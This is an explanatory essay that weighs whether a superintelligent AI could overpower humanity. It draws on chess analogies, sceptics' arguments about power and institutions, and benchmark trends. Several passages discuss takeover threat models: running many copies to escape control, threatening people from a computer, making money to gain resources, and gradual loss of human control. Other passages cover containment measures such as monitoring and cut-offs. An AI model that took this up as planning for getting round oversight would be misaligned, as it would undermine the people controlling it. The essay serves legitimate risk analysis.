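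Fixed rules are the condition the world most obviously lacks. A chess player knows every rule but can't work out all the consequences. Outside chess, people don't know all the rules either. Yudkowsky gives the example of an air conditioner, whose cold air would surprise medieval craftsmen even if they had built it from a plan. People can also win a real game of chess by ignoring the rules. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways such as bribing the opponent with candy, drugging them and switching pieces while they look away.

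The lack of fixed rules could favour the more capable side because, as the table above shows, more options help a player who can tell which ones are good. But it also gives the weaker side new options. For example, a child who has no chance against Stockfish on the board can close the laptop.

Greater skill also helps only when the opponent's play can be improved on. Noughts and crosses is so simple that a person can learn to play it perfectly, and the game always ends in a draw when both sides do. A superintelligence could therefore not beat such a person. The person would also understand its moves, because they already know which moves are best. This is why Vinge's principle applies only to domains too complicated for perfect play. Perfect play must also exist in chess, but neither people nor programs know what it is.

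The exception for noughts and crosses holds only as long as the players stick to the rules. Arbital defines a *rich domain* as one too large and irregular for us to search for all the best strategies. It ranks a real game of noughts and crosses as richer than chess played strictly by the rules, because a real opponent can cheat. Some researchers have proposed using the exception for safety, by building an AI that can only answer questions and giving it so few options that its intelligence would bring little advantage. A central difficulty, according to Arbital, is knowing that the options really are that few.

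Chess players start with the same sixteen pieces and take turns. White has a small advantage, but players can swap colours, so the results mostly reflect skill. Adding more human players doesn't help much. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* says its author would bet their life savings on DeepMind's program AlphaZero against all the world's grandmasters working together on one move a day. Nobody has tried this, but the bet seems safe, because the extra grandmasters would contribute ideas but still have only sixteen pieces to play with.

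Unlike in chess, more people on the human side of a conflict with an AI would mean more resources. Humanity would start with billions of people and nearly all the factories and weapons, while the AI would start on computers that people own and supply with power. But the AI might have advantages that no chess player has, such as running many copies of itself. Odds games, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, show that skill can make up for some disadvantage. Yudkowsky and Soares write that Carlsen could probably beat most people even if he started without a rook.

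Chess is only part of their case that an AI could overcome a poor start. Their book's chapter "We'd Lose" also discusses how an AI could threaten people from inside a computer, and whether it would need a long time to gain a decisive technological advantage. The claim that an AI would win depends heavily on the answers to both questions, because even Stockfish can't win with only a king.

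## The case that being cleverer does not decide the outcome

Many sceptics accept that chess engines easily beat people and that AI will overtake people at a great deal else, but they doubt that this would put an AI in charge. They think people's power over the world doesn't come mainly from the quality of their individual brains, so an AI with a better brain would not automatically gain that power.

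### Chess engines and chief executives

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman begin with the pocket calculator. A ten-dollar calculator can do sums that no human can, and nobody fears that calculators will take over. Barak and Edelman understand why chess engines are more worrying. A modern engine gains nothing from a human partner, and a self-taught engine will sacrifice its queen to win later, for reasons that even its programmers may not understand. Barak and Edelman also accept, for the sake of argument, that a single AI system will one day far outperform all of today's humans in many fields.

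Barak and Edelman's argument depends on how long it takes to find out whether a piece of work is good. They count designing a bridge as a short-term goal, because an engineer can test the design before anyone builds it. Winning a game of chess is another. Maximising a country's output over the next generation is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge the plan with confidence until the country has carried it out. Barak and Edelman expect AI to be far better than people at short-term work but to have little or no advantage in long-term strategy, where events become too hard to predict for cleverness to help much.

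Someone playing Stockfish isn't allowed to consult another engine, but people in a conflict with an AI could use all the other AI they had. Barak and Edelman imagine two rival companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other made up entirely of AI. Both have excellent engineers, so the all-AI company would need a much better strategist to pull ahead. They argue that humanity would lose control only if AIs with long-term goals were so much more useful than other AIs that nobody could compete without them.

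As evidence, they cite figures on Swedish men that the economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues took from army entrance tests:

| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
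| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

Executives and politicians make the longest-range decisions, yet they score lower than doctors on a cognitive test. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean. The test cannot show this, because its scores run from 1 to 9 with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so even a perfect score is only two standard deviations above the mean. In the same table, the chief executives of larger companies have higher scores, which counts against their argument. The comparison with doctors does suggest that leaders need other qualities besides a high score, but it is poor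 evidence about a mind far outside the human range.

Barak and Edelman also doubt that the training method behind many game-playing programs would produce a master strategist. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and gets a reward when it succeeds. Suppose the reward comes only after *H* steps, and each step has a probability *p* of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching the reward is then

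(1 − *p*)^*H*

If the program has a 1% chance of failing at each step, it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts. A chess program can also go back to an earlier position and try another move, but a company can't go back and remake last year's decisions.

They therefore expect powerful systems to learn mostly from short-term objectives and to have no goals beyond them. Their example is GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT that learned to predict the next word of human writing. A model trained to maximize its total score over a long text might write "blah" repeatedly, because after ten or so the next "blah" is easy to predict. GPT-3 didn't do this because its training never rewarded it for making one prediction worse to improve later ones.

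A reader of the essay objected that scientists have long-term goals too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a proof of the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed it, though it was far from obvious that the outline would be useful. Many executives look no further than the next quarter. If the reader is right, an AI that excels at research would already have some of the skill that Barak and Edelman reserve for leaders. Another reader pointed out that an AI doesn't need to be better at strategy in general, because one plan that people fail to see through could be enough.

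The line between short-term and long-term systems has also become harder to draw. In 2026 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both sceptics, wrote in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology of mounting evidence that AI agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. These tasks are still far shorter than a national strategy. But Barak and Edelman admit in a footnote that training an AI only on short-term goals might accidentally give it long-term ones. They think this looks easier to avoid than aligning an AI that is meant to have long-term goals. Whether people can avoid it matters because the human chief executive in their example relies on a staff of AIs.

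### Cats, emus and castaways

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made a similar argument with animals. In his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), he asked how Stephen Hawking would get an unwilling cat into a carrier. He said Hawking could spend his career studying cat psychology and still not talk the cat into it. Hawking could barely move, but Cegłowski argued that an AI on a server would have no body at all and would have to get what it wanted by talking to people. He added that even Einstein, who was physically strong, would have trouble with a determined cat.

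A cat is hard to persuade because it doesn't understand language and has no use for money. An AI dealing with people would have neither problem. Hanson made a related point that people can't offer ants a reward for working. In real life, Hawking would have asked somebody else to put the cat in the carrier. This fits Cegłowski's view that cleverness alone achieves little, but an AI without a body could also get things done by asking people.

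Cegłowski's next example is from 1932, when Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to kill the emus that were damaging farmers' crops. The birds scattered and the soldiers gave up. This really happened, so it shows that the cleverer side can fail. But Australia sent only a few soldiers and had little at stake, and people exterminated another bird, the dodo, without organising a campaign.

Cegłowski argues that an intelligent machine might not want to conquer anything. His example is a roommate, the cleverest person he ever met, who spent his days smoking cannabis and playing *World of Warcraft*. Some machines may be like this, but the argument is about motives and has no bearing on who would win a conflict. Companies are also unlikely to sell many AI agents that do nothing.

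Cegłowski's best example is *Gilligan's Island*, a 1960s American television comedy. The castaways include a brilliant professor who makes a radio out of coconuts, but they never build a boat. Cegłowski says Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to start making microchips again if they were on a desert island. They would be just as clever, but they wouldn't have the mines, factories and suppliers their work depends on.

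The best reply is that an AI would start with a whole civilization around it rather than on a desert island. Companies train their systems on vast amounts of human writing and then connect them to computers, customers and the internet. An AI would still lack the know-how that people have never written down, and it would have to rely on others for physical work.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. For example, a program may be capable of designing a bridge, but the design doesn't change the environment until somebody builds it.

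Narayanan and Kapoor think that Yudkowsky's line from the mouse to Einstein measures the wrong thing. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. In that sense, modern humans are already superintelligent compared with people who had no technology. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool and see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who are using it.

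They admit that chess is different. Barak and Edelman note that teams of humans and engines consistently beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s, but a person working with an engine today can hardly do better than accept its suggestions. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the engines' dominance to speed, which they think matters this much in few real-world tasks. Where speed does matter, as in a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

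The blogger Scott Alexander replied that human abilities evolved on the African savannah, where nothing favoured the best possible forecasters. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had meant people with modern tools, including AI. On this reading, better AI also makes people more capable, and they can keep up as long as they know how to use what it gives them. In chess, people reached a point where they could add nothing more. Narayanan and Kapoor think this will rarely happen elsewhere, but counting AI among people's tools doesn't show that they are right.

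Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, so they rely on keeping capable systems from gaining power. Yudkowsky and Bostrom doubt that anyone could keep a superintelligence from gaining power, and want to make sure that it has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would give each system access only to what its task requires, monitor it, and install automatic cut-offs that stop it when something goes wrong. On a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute on international affairs, Kapoor argued that even a capable system needs human and institutional choices before it can wield power in the real world.

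The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, expects people to make those choices quickly. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users set the pace, and that the ones who matter most are AI companies, governments and armies. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The figures measure different things, and neither shows how often doctors defer to the machine. The evidence on armies is more worrying for the sceptics. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025, but Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explicitly leaves out military AI, which is a serious gap in any argument about who would win a conflict.

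People could also give up power while keeping their jobs. According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan expects AI to take over most of the decision-making from a chief executive like Apple's Tim Cook. This goes much further than Barak and Edelman, who thought a sensible board was unlikely to trust an AI's strategy blindly. An executive who usually follows the AI's advice still has the authority to overrule it, but may no longer know when to use that authority.

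Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified their view more than changed it. In their guide, they write that many of the limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the AI, so a system could not remove them by improving its own design. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each version helps to build a better one. They also say they don't know what comes after the world of advanced AI they describe. Their argument is therefore mostly about how people can stay in control of the AI systems that exist before then.

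### Numbers, tools and institutions

All these sceptics think people are powerful because there are many of them, they work together, and they build on what earlier generations learned. The writer David Chapman, in *Better without AI*, observes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Powerful technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because of changes in culture. Similarly, Barak and Edelman argue that Isaac Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and had more to build on.

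Chimpanzees had as much time, however, and built nothing comparable. Barak and Edelman themselves say that humans are far better than chimpanzees at passing on knowledge, an ability that presumably depends on the brain. A difference between individual brains may therefore have made the later accumulation of knowledge possible, even if it took a very long time to matter.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) criticizes a common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. Patel writes that this definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, and physicists do not run the world. Leaders are powerful because many people accept their authority and work with them. Richard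 Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi also defend the importance of institutions. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they complain that some writers treat human-level AI as a philosopher's stone that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress.

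But AI could have numbers, tools and institutions of its own. A company can run as many copies of an AI engineer as its computers allow, which nobody could do with Trevithick. Patel expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in the ordinary capitalist way, without needing a single AI that outthinks the world. A reader replied that thousands of nearly identical copies, all far more capable than people and pursuing the same goals, might be impossible to stop. Human organisations need authority and trust partly because their members want different things, so copies might need less of both.

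The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the ability to create and maintain copies among the capabilities that could help an AI escape human control. It treats the conditions in which people deploy the AI as a separate factor, which is consistent with the sceptics' point that being cleverer does not decide the outcome. For example, copies need computers and electricity, which people supply.

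Some critics conclude that a superintelligence would protect humanity, as people have reason to protect the plants that make their oxygen. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) replies that a superintelligence would be better than people at planning and persuasion, and so would probably find ways to get resources without their help. It could make money on financial markets, for instance. This reply assumes that superior skills would bring power, which the sceptics dispute. Money is also useful only while people accept it. Still, an AI that could pay people would not need an army from the start.

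AI might also gain power without conflict, if people gradually hand over control of their institutions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes earlier work by Jan Kulveit and colleagues on a future in which people can no longer "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This wouldn't require an AI that is better than people at everything. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), more limited systems can be hard to control if people use enough of them or connect them to important decisions. If the sceptics are right about where power comes from, a single very clever AI is less of a threat than the chess comparison suggests, while a large population of AIs running companies and governments is a greater threat than it suggests.

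### Assuming that the AI exists

Barak and Edelman accept that someone will build an AI far more capable than people. Newport does not, and he complains that people who talk of ants and skyscrapers assume it. He thinks ChatGPT led some people to ask what would happen *when* superintelligence arrived, rather than *if* it did. He writes that believers in superintelligence, when pressed, say that an AI slightly smarter than people would build a smarter one, and so on. Newport calls this a sleight of hand, because it doesn't explain how to build an AI that could start the process.

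He is right that the comparisons provide no such explanation. But as the safety researcher who answered the dinosaur comparison pointed out, a warning about what a superintelligence might do may still be worth heeding. People move a space heater away from the curtains without waiting for proof that it will start a fire. The researcher put the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at about even.

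Newport also wrote that nobody had any idea how to make AI systems that could build cutting-edge successors on their own. But AI companies have at least part of a method, because AI development already relies heavily on AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role to grow gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no such moment, but expects the growth to be extremely fast.

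## How much room there is above the cleverest human

Newport objected that people who warn about superintelligence take its possibility for granted. Yudkowsky makes the best-known argument that it is possible in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, where he draws a scale of intelligence. He puts the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left-hand end and leaves the rest of the scale empty.

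Yudkowsky puts the two humans close together because their brains have the same design. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he likens any genetic advantage of Einstein's to a tweak to an engine. A chimpanzee's brain differs far more from both, and a chimpanzee could not tell the two men apart.

Bostrom used a similar scale in *Superintelligence* and added two higher levels, the combined intellectual ability of all humanity and, vastly beyond that, "strong superintelligence". The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the passage in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). In 2015 Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, turned the line into a staircase with animals on the lower steps and many empty steps above the humans. A chimpanzee can't understand how people build a skyscraper, and Urban thought we would be just as unable to understand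 a machine two steps above us.

### Width, speed and room above

People use the picture to claim that the differences between humans are small on the full scale of intelligence, and that AI will therefore pass quickly from ordinary ability to genius. Scott Alexander illustrates the second claim in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), on the blog Slate Star Codex. In his example, an AI that reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030 might reach the level of an ordinary person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day.

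The claim about speed doesn't follow from brain anatomy alone. In *The range of human intelligence*, the research group AI Impacts distinguishes how well a mind performs from how much work it takes to build a machine that performs as well. Two brains with nearly the same design can take very different amounts of work to match. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, so people would differ in ability even if making a better brain were extremely hard. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine will often make it worse, however hard the machine was to design. AI Impacts gives the extreme example of a brain-dead person, who often has much the same brain structure as a living one. Nobody would conclude that an AI as capable as the first is nearly as capable as the second.

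Neither claim shows that there is much room above Einstein, because humans could be bunched together at the top of the scale. Yudkowsky admits that he filled the right side of his line with examples from science fiction, such as planet-sized computers, and that fiction is not evidence.

*My Childhood Role Model* contains a better argument for the gap claim. Human brains evolved for hunting deer and arguing over who gets the meat, but people have to use them for physics. Multiplying two three-digit numbers without paper takes a person's full concentration, even with trillions of connections between brain cells. Yudkowsky also calculates that if an important insight takes five minutes, someone awake for sixteen hours a day has time for 5,760 a month, which is far more than any scientist has. He is right that there is room above us in arithmetic, where even the cheapest calculator outperforms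 people. His argument also gives a reason to expect room above us in science, though it doesn't show how much.

### Distances depend on the unit

Yudkowsky showed his line at a conference in 2006, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter disagreed, saying, "I think Einstein should be way off on the right." Yudkowsky was speechless, and his essay doesn't record any reasons Hofstadter gave.

There is a good case for Hofstadter's view if the line measures what people achieve. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley, who found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. But a large difference in achievement may come from a small difference in the brain. *Rapid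 capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, an essay that defends the claim about speed, argues that this happens around Einstein's level. So Hofstadter could be right about differences in achievement, and Yudkowsky about differences in the brain.

Chess shows how much the choice of unit matters, because the same results give two very different lines. One can measure players by their Elo ratings, or by the odds those ratings imply against a beginner. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten:

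| Player | Elo rating | Distance from beginner to Stockfish, by rating | Odds against a beginner | Distance from beginner to Stockfish, by odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 800 | 0% | 1 to 1 | 0% |
| Average player | 1500 | 24% | 56 to 1 | 0.0003% |
| Carlsen at his peak | 2882 | 72% | 160,000 to 1 | 0.9% |
| Stockfish | about 3700 | 100% | 18 million to 1 | 100% |

Chess skill can be plotted on a line by rating or by odds, and neither unit is wrong. Carlsen is far to the right, where Hofstadter put Einstein, if the line is measured by rating. If it is measured by odds, he and the average player are almost at the same point and nearly all of the line lies beyond them, as in Yudkowsky's drawing.

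Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has the equal steps of a thermometer. If one person gets six out of ten in a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths but not 50% better. Test scores can rank AI models but can't measure the gaps between them. Ability is easier to measure in chess, since being good at the game is almost the same as winning it. Even there, Lewis doubts that an engine that never loses to people is infinitely better than they are.

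Comparisons between animals also depend on whether we measure gaps as ratios or differences. Alexander used the encephalization quotient, which relates brain size to body size and is a rough guide to intelligence. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times versus three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (five points versus two).

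### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to ranking minds along a single line of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are a great many goals and environments, and different minds are suited to different ones. People can read, for example, but can't find their way by echo as bats can. There is no neutral way to decide how much each goal or environment should count, so two equally reasonable formulas for scoring every mind could give very different results.

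Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because its strengths and weaknesses don't come in the combinations we know from people. A program may be superhuman at one task and poor at another that any child can do. It may even make bizarre mistakes at the task it is good at, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle. They compare these mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans are unintelligent. They warn against judging an AI stupid because of one absurd failure, or assuming from a high IQ score that it can do much besides IQ tests.

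A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay at the blog Overcoming Bias defended the single scale by arguing that any really intelligent system should be able to adapt to a wide range of environments. But adaptability is also a matter of degree, and somebody still has to choose the range of environments.

The objection weakens the drawing more than the gap claim. A mind that is better than another at every task is more capable no matter how the tasks are weighted, so the comparison doesn't need a scale. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires something close to this. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a system is much less likely than one with superhuman strengths and some lasting weaknesses. Whether those weaknesses would protect anyone depends on which tasks they affect.

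### How long AI took to cross the human range

The claim about speed can be checked against the history of AI, because time in years doesn't depend on the unit used to measure intelligence. AI Impacts collected cases in which programs started at the level of weak human players and ended above the strongest. The longest record is in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). A program played at about a beginner's level in 1957. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but no program's rating passed the highest human rating until 2006, when Rybka reached 2902. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, gives a similar history for Go in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). A listing by AI Impacts (2020) adds ImageNet, a test in which programs identify what is in a photograph.

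| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner, 1957 | above any human rating, 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | respectable amateur, 1952 | world class, 1994 | about 40 |
| Go | beginner, before 1987 | superhuman, 2017 | more than 30 |
| ImageNet | untrained person | trained person | 3 |
| *Jeopardy!* (a television quiz) | lower champion level | above the world champion, 2011 | 2 or 3 |

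The *Jeopardy!* program crossed only the top of the human range. AI Impacts guesses that crossing the whole range would have taken at least a decade. Even so, the board games are strong evidence that programs do not cross the human range in days or months, at least with the methods programmers used at the time.

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw these figures, and had used Go as an example of it. In 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it a head start of eleven stones. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one. Programs improved quickly in the last stage, but they had taken decades to get through the amateur ranks.

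Alexander considered several explanations for why programs can spend years between the worst and best humans at a task. One is that brains are built for other things, so playing chess on a brain is like building a calculator out of blocks inside a video game. Most people would then play almost as badly as possible, and the best players would be those who could put more of their brain to work. Alexander doubted this because self-driving cars were also stuck between the worst and best drivers in 2017, and brains did evolve to steer around objects. Another is that programs are far above us at some parts of a task and far below us at others, so their average stays within the human range for years, though he found it surprising that this would happen so often. This explanation fits well with strange intelligence.

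Alexander thought the best explanation was that the range of human intelligence really is wide. He imagined a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI improving at a steady rate would spend most of its time within the human range, which would make the claim about speed false. But Alexander thought this would also be bad news, because it would mean that evolution had raised intelligence enormously in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design exists. A wide human range therefore gives no reason to expect that there is little room above it.

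One of Alexander's readers attributed the slow rise of chess programs to their method. Early programs searched through possible moves and replies, and looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions to check. So even though computers became exponentially faster, the programs could look only a little further ahead each year. If that is right, the 49 years reflect a weak method as well as a wide human range. Another reader noted that people hold contests between humans and machines only where both have a chance. The list therefore leaves out skills such as arithmetic, in which calculators were never at the level of a mediocre accountant.

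The chess record is also the best evidence of how much room there is above human ability. From 1957 to 2006, the leading programs gained about 43 rating points a year. From 2006 to 2020, they gained about 47 a year, reaching 3558. Their progress didn't slow when they passed the best human, and AI Impacts knows of no upper limit. The ratings from the 1950s are rough estimates, but the pattern is what we would expect if the human level had no special significance in chess.

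### General models up to late 2026

Language models are a better test of Yudkowsky's picture than board games because they can be tested on many kinds of work. In 2025 Yudkowsky said he had been wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming as smart as a village idiot to seeming as smart as Einstein. He did not retract his claims about the room above Einstein. He also argued that the delay was short by historical standards, at less than 7% of AI's 75 years, and that models had arguably reached the village-idiot level only in 2024.

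The delay may come from how language models are trained rather than from the width of the human range. They first learn by imitating human writing, which brings them to roughly ordinary human ability very quickly because ordinary people have written so much. Geniuses wrote very little of that text, so developers have to find other ways to improve the models further. An AI that learned differently might cross the human range at a different speed.

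AI systems have risen quickly through the range of human scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six hard problems for secondary-school students. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. In 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Yudkowsky had thought this more likely than the AI researcher Paul Christiano did, and won a bet with him. AFP reported in July 2026 that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had scored full marks. According to NDTV, so did seven of the 666 human contestants.

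AI went from just below gold to a perfect score at the mathematical olympiad in two years. The contestants are among the best young mathematicians in their countries, so that improvement spans only the upper part of the range of ability for their age, and many professional mathematicians are better. The olympiad can't measure how much better than the winners it is possible to be, because the maximum score is 42.

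#### Task lengths

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a scale with no maximum score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, mostly in software. It estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

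In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tried several ways of handling uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours might really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

A time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, so it doesn't place the model between the village idiot and Einstein. The length of a task is the time a person takes to do it, which depends on the person. Lewis reports that on tasks that came from maintaining METR's software, METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it had recruited. The engineers presumably knew the code, but the difference shows how widely human times can vary. Measuring the room above people is harder still, because when nobody METR recruits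 can finish a task, it has to estimate how long a person would need.

Lewis also shows why a longer horizon shouldn't be read as a proportional increase in ability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If minutes measured capability, that update would have been a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI. In fact, the horizon doubled about 1.3 times. The measurement for Opus 4.6 was also very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

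The models' abilities remain uneven. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimization. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with records of real work inside AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect this unevenness, which makes any single date for AI passing the human level arbitrary.

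#### Research judgement

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models and human experts design experiments and interpret the results, which is part of the judgement that scientists call research taste. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research and recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem. The same AI coding agent ran the experiments that each model or expert proposed, so programming skill made little difference. Each attempt could use a powerful graphics chip for 40 hours.

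Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much of that time each participant needed to reach a given score. If the best expert attempt took 20 hours and a model took 10, the model's *compute multiplier* was 2. GPT-4, from June 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Little more than three years later, Claude Opus 5.5, the best model in the study, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Chess programs took 49 years to cross the human range. The study doesn't measure how wide the human range is on its own tasks, though, because Jaffe and Sherburn recruited no ordinary people and nobody knows where GPT-4 would rank among them.

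The speed of improvement here also depends on the unit. The compute multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, ignoring how long each participant took to reach them. By that measure, the models' results relative to the experts' doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. If these trends continued for a year, the first would produce a 16-fold improvement and the second less than a twofold one.

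Progress on these problems was easier to judge than in most research because participants had a clear score to check. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance. The scoring method also wasn't hidden from the experts, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with them under equal conditions. *rTaste* (2026), another study of research judgement, points out that TasteVal gives participants the problem to work on. TasteVal therefore doesn't test the ability to choose a problem worth solving, which is a large part of what made Einstein exceptional.

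Jaffe and Sherburn designed the problems so that the best possible scores were far beyond what experts achieve, which leaves room for a model to show superhuman ability. They also had another AI check 540 of the models' submissions for new ideas. It found no component that wasn't already in the literature, either in those submissions or in the experts'. Opus 5.5 did better than the experts by choosing and combining known methods more efficiently, so there is room above these experts even without new ideas. However, most problems had only two or three experts, and the best researcher in the world might have done much better than any of them.

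## Whether greater resources can beat greater skill

An AI far more capable than humans might still lose a conflict if it started with too few resources, so the claim that it would win depends partly on how large a disadvantage skill can overcome. The closest thing to an experiment is chess at odds, where players can choose exactly which pieces the stronger side gives up. By December 2025, players had played more than a million such games against one family of programs.

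### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, who has a rating of about 1100, tried several handicaps against Stockfish 14. titotal estimates the engine's rating at 3549, which would give the blogger one win in 1.3 million games from an even start. Stockfish played at the highest level on the chess site Lichess, with one second per move.

Chess players usually count a pawn as one point, a knight or a bishop as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine. Each side's starting pieces are worth 39 points in total, excluding the king.

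| Stockfish starts without | Points, titotal to Stockfish | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a queen | 39 to 30 | titotal won nine games out of ten |
| two bishops | 39 to 33 | two wins each |
| a rook | 39 to 34 | first draw after about 20 games, first win after about 50 |
| a knight | 39 to 36 | titotal lost every game |

When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal avoided obvious blunders and traded pieces at every opportunity. Trading all the bishops and knights would change the material count from 39 points against 30 to 27 against 18, raising titotal's lead from 30% to 50%. Trading the rooks as well would leave 17 against 8. Each trade also left Stockfish with fewer pieces to trap titotal's, and so fewer ways to win back material.

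titotal found it far harder to beat Stockfish with rook odds than with two-bishop odds, although the two handicaps differ by only one point in the usual piece values. A rook starts in the corner and often does little until late in the game. Until then titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and had usually lost most of the lead by the time the extra rook came into play.

titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and thought it pointless to go into the details of the fight. titotal replied that the same reasoning would make Stockfish the certain winner at queen odds, which it isn't. If people discovered a hostile AI early, they might have an enormous advantage in resources, with the world's armies on one side and an AI that still depends on human electricity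 and computers on the other. A less intelligent AI that cooperated with people might also be able to defeat a more intelligent one that didn't.

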